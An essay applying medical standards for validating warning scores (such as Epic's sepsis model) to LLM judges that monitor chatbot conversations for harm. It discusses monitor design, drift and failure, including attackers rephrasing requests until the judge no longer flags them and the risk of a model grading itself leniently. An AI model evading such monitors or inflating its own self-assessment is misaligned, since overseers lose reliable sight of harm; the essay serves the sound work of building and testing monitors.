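Doctors and patients often value outcomes differently, and Wynants and colleagues hold that the patient's view ultimately matters more. This makes sense in medicine, where the same person suffers from a missed cancer or an unnecessary operation. In chatbot monitoring, the two kinds of error harm different people. Harmless users lose privacy or access because of false alarms, while the victim of a missed fraud may never have used the chatbot. The company pays the reviewers and loses customers it wrongly blocks, but it may bear little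 of the harm from a miss. A company that considers only its own losses will probably set C_FN too low, except for harms that would bring lawsuits or bad publicity.

Experts can't settle the ratio from data alone. Wynants and colleagues describe how American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment in 2013 and another national body later raised it. They suggest asking people for the highest and lowest number of false positives they would accept to find one true case. Suppose a company's safety team would accept 70 and a group of privacy advocates only 10, which correspond to threshold probabilities of 1.4% and 9.1%. With the invented figures above, a score threshold of 8 has the highest net benefit for both groups, so they can agree on it without resolving their disagreement about values. They would disagree if they had to choose between 7 and 9.

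Companies should at least publish the ratio they use. Outsiders could then argue about whether 10 or 70 is right, and an attacker would learn very little about which wording gets past the judge.

Some harms are very hard to value in dollars. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019) notes that the gains and losses in the net benefit formula are impossible to measure in most applications. For a tumour, a reasonable range of values is often enough. For a conversation that might help someone start an epidemic, estimates of the expected harm could range from $10 million to $10 billion. If a false alarm costs $10, the threshold probability is between one in a million and one in a billion. No judge can distinguish such small probabilities, and depending on the estimate, the rule could require reading a few conversations or nearly all of them.

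This is the main argument for a sensitivity floor, a requirement that the judge catch at least, say, 95% of a given kind of severe case. The team then chooses the highest threshold that meets the floor. Nobody has to put a monetary value on an epidemic, and managers can't quietly raise the threshold to spend less on reviewers. Outsiders can also test whether a company meets the requirement. If the true sensitivity is below 95%, the judge has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 cases in a test set of 59 independent cases.

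The objection is that a floor still implies how many false alarms to accept for each extra severe conversation found, without anyone having to defend that number. In the example, a floor of 85% rules out the threshold of 8, which catches 80% of severe conversations. Lowering the threshold to 7 finds 100 more but adds 7,700 false alarms, or 77 for each. If severe conversations were ten times rarer, the same floor would add 770 false alarms for each extra one found. Whether a judge meets the floor also depends on the test cases. A developer can meet it by using easy ones, and a judge that catches 95% of known attacks may miss most new ones.

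A floor makes most sense for a few kinds of catastrophic and irreversible harm, where a wrong estimate of C_FN could be disastrous and the first response is only human review. Even there, the company should report how many false alarms it accepts for each extra case found, so that people can judge whether the floor is justified. For more common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, the company can roughly estimate the costs, and the cost rule makes better use of a limited number of reviewers.

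## What hospitals ask of a warning score, applied to model judges

A threshold that works in one hospital may fail in the next, so medical researchers expect a warning score to pass several tests before and after doctors rely on it. In their usual order, the stages are:

- **Development:** researchers choose the patients, the outcome and the measurements, and decide how the measurements combine into a score.
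- **Internal validation:** they estimate how well the score would do on new patients from the same population.
- **External validation:** they, or preferably other people, test it on data from other hospitals or later years.
- **Silent running:** software calculates the score for current patients without showing it to staff.
- **A trial of its effect:** researchers compare patients whose doctors and nurses get the alerts with similar patients whose doctors and nurses don't.
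- **Monitoring:** the hospital keeps checking the score, and recalibrates or retires it if it stops working.

Internal validation is necessary because a score looks better on the data its makers built it from than it does on new data. Gerry and colleagues recommend bootstrapping. If a new score has a C-statistic of 0.90 on the 2,000 patients used to build it, the makers draw 2,000 patients at random from the same list, allowing repeats. They rebuild the score on that sample, then test it on both the sample and the full list. They do this several hundred times. If the rebuilt scores' C-statistics average 0.04 higher on their own samples than on the full list, the makers subtract 0.04 from the original 0.90 and report 0.86.

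A team that rewrites a judge's rubric until the scores match 200 expert labels has the same problem. It can't easily use bootstrapping, though, because people would have to rewrite the rubric from scratch for every sample. It needs a second set of labels that nobody looked at while writing the rubric.

Three standards cover different parts of this process. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, including where the data came from, how they defined the outcome, how many patients had it, how they handled missing data and how performance varied between groups of patients. PROBAST+AI (2025) gives people who assess such studies a set of questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, to help them decide whether a result is likely to be misleading and whether it applies to their own patients. DECIDE-AI (2022)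 covers the first small-scale use of an AI system in real care. Researchers should report who used the system, how it fitted into users' work, how often users followed or overrode its advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

Following a reporting checklist makes it easier for readers to recognise a bad score, though it doesn't prevent one. *MHSafeEval* reports its expert check in percentages, so readers have to work out that one expert considered only nine of the dialogues harmless. A report that followed TRIPOD+AI would state that number.

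### Weak evidence for widely used scores

Medicine often falls short of its own standards for warning scores. Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 studies that developed or externally validated early-warning scores, and rated every one at high risk of bias. A study with this rating may still have reached the right result, but its flaws could make the score look better or worse than it is. The rating is strict, since a study fails if any one of four areas is weak, but 98% of the studies would have failed on their statistical analysis alone.

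Many of the studies were too small. Gerry and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome for an external validation, yet a quarter of the validation studies that reported this number had fewer than 35. Researchers often dropped patients with missing measurements, which can distort the results because whether a measurement is missing may depend on how ill the patient is. Only about one in six of the 84 external validations checked calibration, and four showed a calibration curve. None of the 95 studies calculated net benefit.

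Just over half of the validation studies checked whether patients died or had another bad outcome at any time during their hospital stay, or within 30 days. A score can do well on that test by picking out patients who are generally unwell, even if it gives no warning that a patient is about to get worse. Similarly, if a company checked a harm judge's scores against whether the user was ever banned, the judge might do well by recognising certain kinds of users rather than dangerous conversations.

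Some of these scores are nonetheless in daily use. British hospitals must use the National Early Warning Score, and the review includes 40 external validations of it. But Gerry and colleagues warn that claims of "extensive validation" may mislead because the methods were generally poor. Many favourable studies of a model judge are similarly weak evidence if they all compare it with a few dozen labels.

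A second review explains why studies of the same scores can reach opposite conclusions. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, found that 48 studies used more than ten different performance measures. The studies also differed in what they counted as a case. In 34 it was a whole hospital stay, in 12 it was a single set of measurements, and two studies used both definitions. Of the studies that counted whole stays, some used only the first score and others the highest.

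Fang and colleagues compare a score developed at Google with the older National Early Warning Score. Google's score had a C-statistic of 0.93 to 0.94 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for the older score. But Google's researchers tested one score per patient, calculated at the start of the stay, while the other team tested a score for every set of measurements. Readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the scores and how much from the way they were tested. The same problem would arise if one company tested its model judge on single replies and another on whole conversations.

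### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended:

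| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or more | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's C-statistic was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays, with a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would catch 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model caught less than twice as many as chance would.

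The result looks even worse compared with what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics on time. The hospital would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes more from their definitions of sepsis than from arithmetic. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

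The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance elsewhere. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a score that rises after the order partly reflects that suspicion. Similarly, if a transcript includes a moderator's warning to the user, a harm judge may give it a high score because of the warning, and then do badly on new conversations that no moderator has seen.

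Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the C-statistic in earlier external tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trained this one on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital system can adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems, and for each system they found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

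| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| C-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic visits left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site, and its C-statistics were in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But a threshold from one site would not suit another. At a threshold of 14, Michigan misses 40% of cases, and it would miss more if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

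The last row also matters, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, the model's sensitivity was 60% among the remaining 70% of septic visits, so it flagged only about 42% of all septic visits. Excluding the early cases is partly fair, because nobody can give early warning of sepsis that is present on arrival. That reason does not apply when a content filter blocks a harm judge's answer. If a judge returns no score for 300 of 1,000 severe conversations and flags 630 of the other 700, its sensitivity is 63%, not 90%.

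### Whether alerts help patients

A score can predict deterioration well without helping anyone, for example if doctors already know which patients are in danger. Gerry and colleagues note that systematic reviews had found little evidence that early-warning scores improve patients' outcomes. The best-known successes all combined a score with an organised response.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, uses a system called Advance Alert Monitor in its hospitals in northern California. Alerts go first to nurses at a remote centre, who review them and contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if a patient seems to need help. Nineteen hospitals switched the system on at different times, so Escobar and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020) could compare patients who reached the alert threshold after the system went live (15,487 stays) with patients who reached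 it where the system wasn't yet running (28,462 stays). After adjustment for differences between the groups, patients in the first group were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (95% interval 10% to 22%).

Patients in both groups had high scores, so the study measures the effect of the alert together with everything that followed it. It can't show how much of that effect depended on the quality of the score. To find out, researchers would need to give the same nurses alerts from a simpler score. Suppose 20% of high-risk patients die with usual care, 17.5% when the nurses use the simpler score and 17% when they use the better one. The nurses and the simpler score would account for 2.5 points of the 3-percentage-point drop in mortality, and the better score would add 0.5.

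Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals. The system flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours than among the other flagged patients. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it is mainly evidence for responding promptly. The study did not assign response times at random, and staff may have responded faster on quieter wards or to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise.

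In a smaller study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues randomly chose whether emergency staff and a pharmacist would see the warning from Epic's first model. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Even a score with poor discrimination can apparently speed up treatment if it reaches someone ready to act.

This suggests that a company may achieve less by replacing a good judge with a slightly better one than by letting its reviewers act on a flag the same day. It could test both changes. Withholding review from the most serious cases would be wrong, but if the company can't read everything, its reviewers could read a random selection of the conversations just below the threshold. The company could then compare how often users break the rules again with and without a review. If 20% do so without a review and 15%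 with one, about 900 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Requirements for a judge

Each clinical stage has a counterpart for model judges:

| Clinical stage | Requirement for a judge |
|---|---|
| Development | A written statement of what the score is for |
| Internal validation | Blinded expert labels across the whole scale |
| External validation | A test on traffic from the intended setting |
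| Silent running | Live scoring that nobody acts on |
| Trial of its effect | Measured workload and, if possible, a measured effect on harm |
| Monitoring | A fixed anchor set for every version change, and a rule for retiring the score |

The statement of use should name the cases, the property being scored, the threshold and the action. "The judge detects harmful behaviour" is too vague to test. A better statement would be "The judge rates the damage done in finished coding sessions, and an engineer reads every session scored 8 or above within one working day." Automatic suspension at the same score would be a new use and need new evidence.

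The experts who label the reference cases should not see the judge's scores, and the team should give them extra high-scoring cases so that there are enough at every level. Gerry and colleagues recommend a minimum of 100 patients with the outcome, and 100 is also a sensible target for severe cases when testing a judge. A team with only 20 can find out that its judge is bad but can't show that it is good.

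Gerry and colleagues advise splitting large datasets by time, place or hospital, because random halves of the same data are too similar. For the test on real traffic, a company could write its rubric using September's conversations and test it on October's, or write it for two products and test it on a third. All conversations from one user should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the judge may do well in the test because the team adjusted the rubric to that person's way of writing.

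Running a judge silently on live traffic shows, for example, how often it fails to return a score and how many flags it raises on a busy day. It is also ethically troubling, because the judge may detect serious harm while nobody is reading its flags. One solution is to keep acting on the existing monitor's flags while the new judge runs silently. The four health systems did the reverse when they changed models, letting the new model trigger alerts while the old one ran silently. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

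Running two judges on the same traffic also makes them easy to compare. Suppose each flags 1,000 conversations, and 700 of them are flagged by both. Reviewers need to read only the 600 that a single judge flagged. If 90 of the 300 flagged only by the new judge are severe, compared with 30 of the 300 flagged only by the old one, the new judge finds 60 more severe conversations for the same number of flags. The team doesn't need to know how many severe conversations both judges missed, because that number affects both equally.

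A company should measure workload in reviewers' time as well as flags. A flagged chat might take two minutes to read and a flagged coding session an hour, so a small change in the mix of cases can overwhelm a team even if the number of flags stays the same. Flags may also surge after a product launch, much as alerts in all four health systems were most frequent just after patients arrived.

The anchor set should stay private so that its cases don't end up in a model's training data. As well as measuring drift, it can help explain a sudden rise in flags. If the judge's scores on the anchor set have changed, the judge has changed. If they haven't, the traffic has probably changed, and the team needs fresh labels to learn whether the new flags are correct.

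In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the model may have become less accurate because the patients had changed. But the alerts could also have been right, since so many of those patients were very ill, and even correct alerts can disrupt a ward that has no staff to spare.

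A rule for retiring the score is easier to agree on before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, the threshold of 7 had a precision of 8.3%. The company could check 200 randomly chosen flags each month and investigate if fewer than nine are severe. If precision stays at 8.3%, this rule will trigger a needless investigation less than 2% of the time. If precision falls to 3%, the check will detect the drop in the first month about 85% of the time. The company should investigate before retiring the score because precision also falls when the chatbot becomes safer. If the judge is at fault and the team can't repair it by an agreed date, the company should stop acting on the score.

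Few teams need to meet all of these requirements. Someone who sorts transcripts for their own reading needs only a stated use and a small set of labels. A company that suspends accounts or publishes rates should meet every requirement relevant to that use. Very few published studies of judges go beyond comparing scores with expert labels.

### Anthropic's guidance on evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests of its models' safety. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including whether a response makes harm more likely and how severe that harm would be. An evaluation that reports one number therefore has to combine probability and severity.

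Anthropic uses such evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should focus on. It acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". By the clinical standard, each of these decisions is a separate use that needs its own evidence.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also sets out criteria for one type of safety evaluation, as part of a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Several closely match the clinical criteria. Researchers should define exactly what they measure, compare the judge with human experts and report the agreement, include cases of different severity, and test in the setting their claims are about. For instance, a test through the programming interface is not good evidence about a consumer chatbot.

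Some of the advice goes beyond the clinical list. It includes counting both needless refusals and harmful answers as failures, and averaging several runs to reduce random variation. Anthropic also suggests replacing a single overall score with separate pass-or-fail questions. This probably makes judges easier to check, but a team that wants to rank cases by severity then has to decide how to combine the answers.

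Anthropic recommends at least 100 different items for complex tests with several turns, which is a small sample for questions about severity. If 100 items are spread evenly over five levels of severity, only 20 are at the highest level. A model that fails two of those 20 has an observed failure rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%.

The wellbeing criteria don't include silent running, reviewers' workload or a rule for retiring the judge. That is reasonable for an evaluation that researchers run on a prepared set of cases, since no reviewer is waiting for its flags. A company that used the same judge as a live monitor would have to add all three.

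Anthropic also warns against evaluations in which a model grades itself or related models. Its self-assessment system, in which Claude rates its own conversations, appears to go against this advice, but it has a different purpose. In an evaluation, lenient self-grading makes the product look safer than it is. Anthropic uses self-assessment mainly to find misuse by customers, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. The system would need an independent check if Anthropic used it to measure how often Claude gives harmful answers.

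### Where the comparison breaks down

Usually no later event can confirm a harm score. Hospital warning scores have an advantage here, but it is smaller for sepsis, which has no single decisive test. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if there were signs of organ damage and a doctor had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. This definition classes patients as non-septic if nobody suspected or treated their sepsis. An expert's reading of a transcript is a weaker standard than a death certificate, but perhaps not much weaker than this definition of sepsis.

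Another difference from hospitals is that some users try to get a low score. An attacker who loses an account can rephrase the request until the judge no longer flags it. Suppose a judge catches 90% of severe conversations during silent running, and half of all severe conversations come from people who are willing to experiment. If the judge later catches only 30% of their attempts and still catches 90% of the rest, its overall sensitivity drops to 60%, although neither the judge nor the threshold has changed. A validation against attackers therefore goes out of date quickly, and a team should repeat it with new attacks. The problem is much smaller for users in a mental-health crisis, who usually have no reason to hide it.

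A model judge can change whenever its vendor updates it. Anyone can calculate the National Early Warning Score by hand, and the same measurements will give the same score next year. Epic's model is proprietary, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, nearly three years after the second came out. Companies that rent a judge may not be able to keep an old version. With self-assessment, the chatbot model is also the judge, so the judge changes with each new release. If flags fall after a release, the new model may be giving users less help with harmful requests, or it may be worse at noticing them. The company can tell which only by having both versions score the same conversations.

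A good warning score can look bad when treatment prevents the deterioration it predicted. Suppose 100 hospital patients will deteriorate without treatment. A score flags 80 of them along with 320 other patients, and prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the 80. The records show only 60 deteriorations, 40 of them flagged, so the score's sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%, and its precision 10% instead of 20%. Fang and colleagues excluded studies in which a score was already guiding care, partly because such studies also measure how well staff respond.

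Alerts can also distort the results in the opposite direction. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders help classify the patient as septic. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made Epic's model look more accurate than it is, although the rate of sepsis at the four systems did not change after they introduced the model.

Model judges have an advantage here if the reference label is a blinded expert's rating of the transcript. When a reviewer stops a fraud, the transcript stays the same, so an expert who reads it later can still see how dangerous the conversation was. This doesn't work for a monitor that blocks replies, because blocking a reply changes the rest of the conversation.

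The clearest advantage of a model judge is that it can score old cases again. Hospitals can apply a new formula to old records, but only to the measurements staff took at the time. A new judge can use exactly the same input as the old one. At the price Sunkavalli paid for scoring essays, rescoring 50,000 archived conversations would cost about $210, though long ones would cost more. Before adopting the new judge, the team could then see which confirmed severe cases it would have missed. The team could also change one detail in a conversation, such as the user's stated age or the assistant's apology, and see how the score changes, which a hospital can't do with a patient's symptoms.
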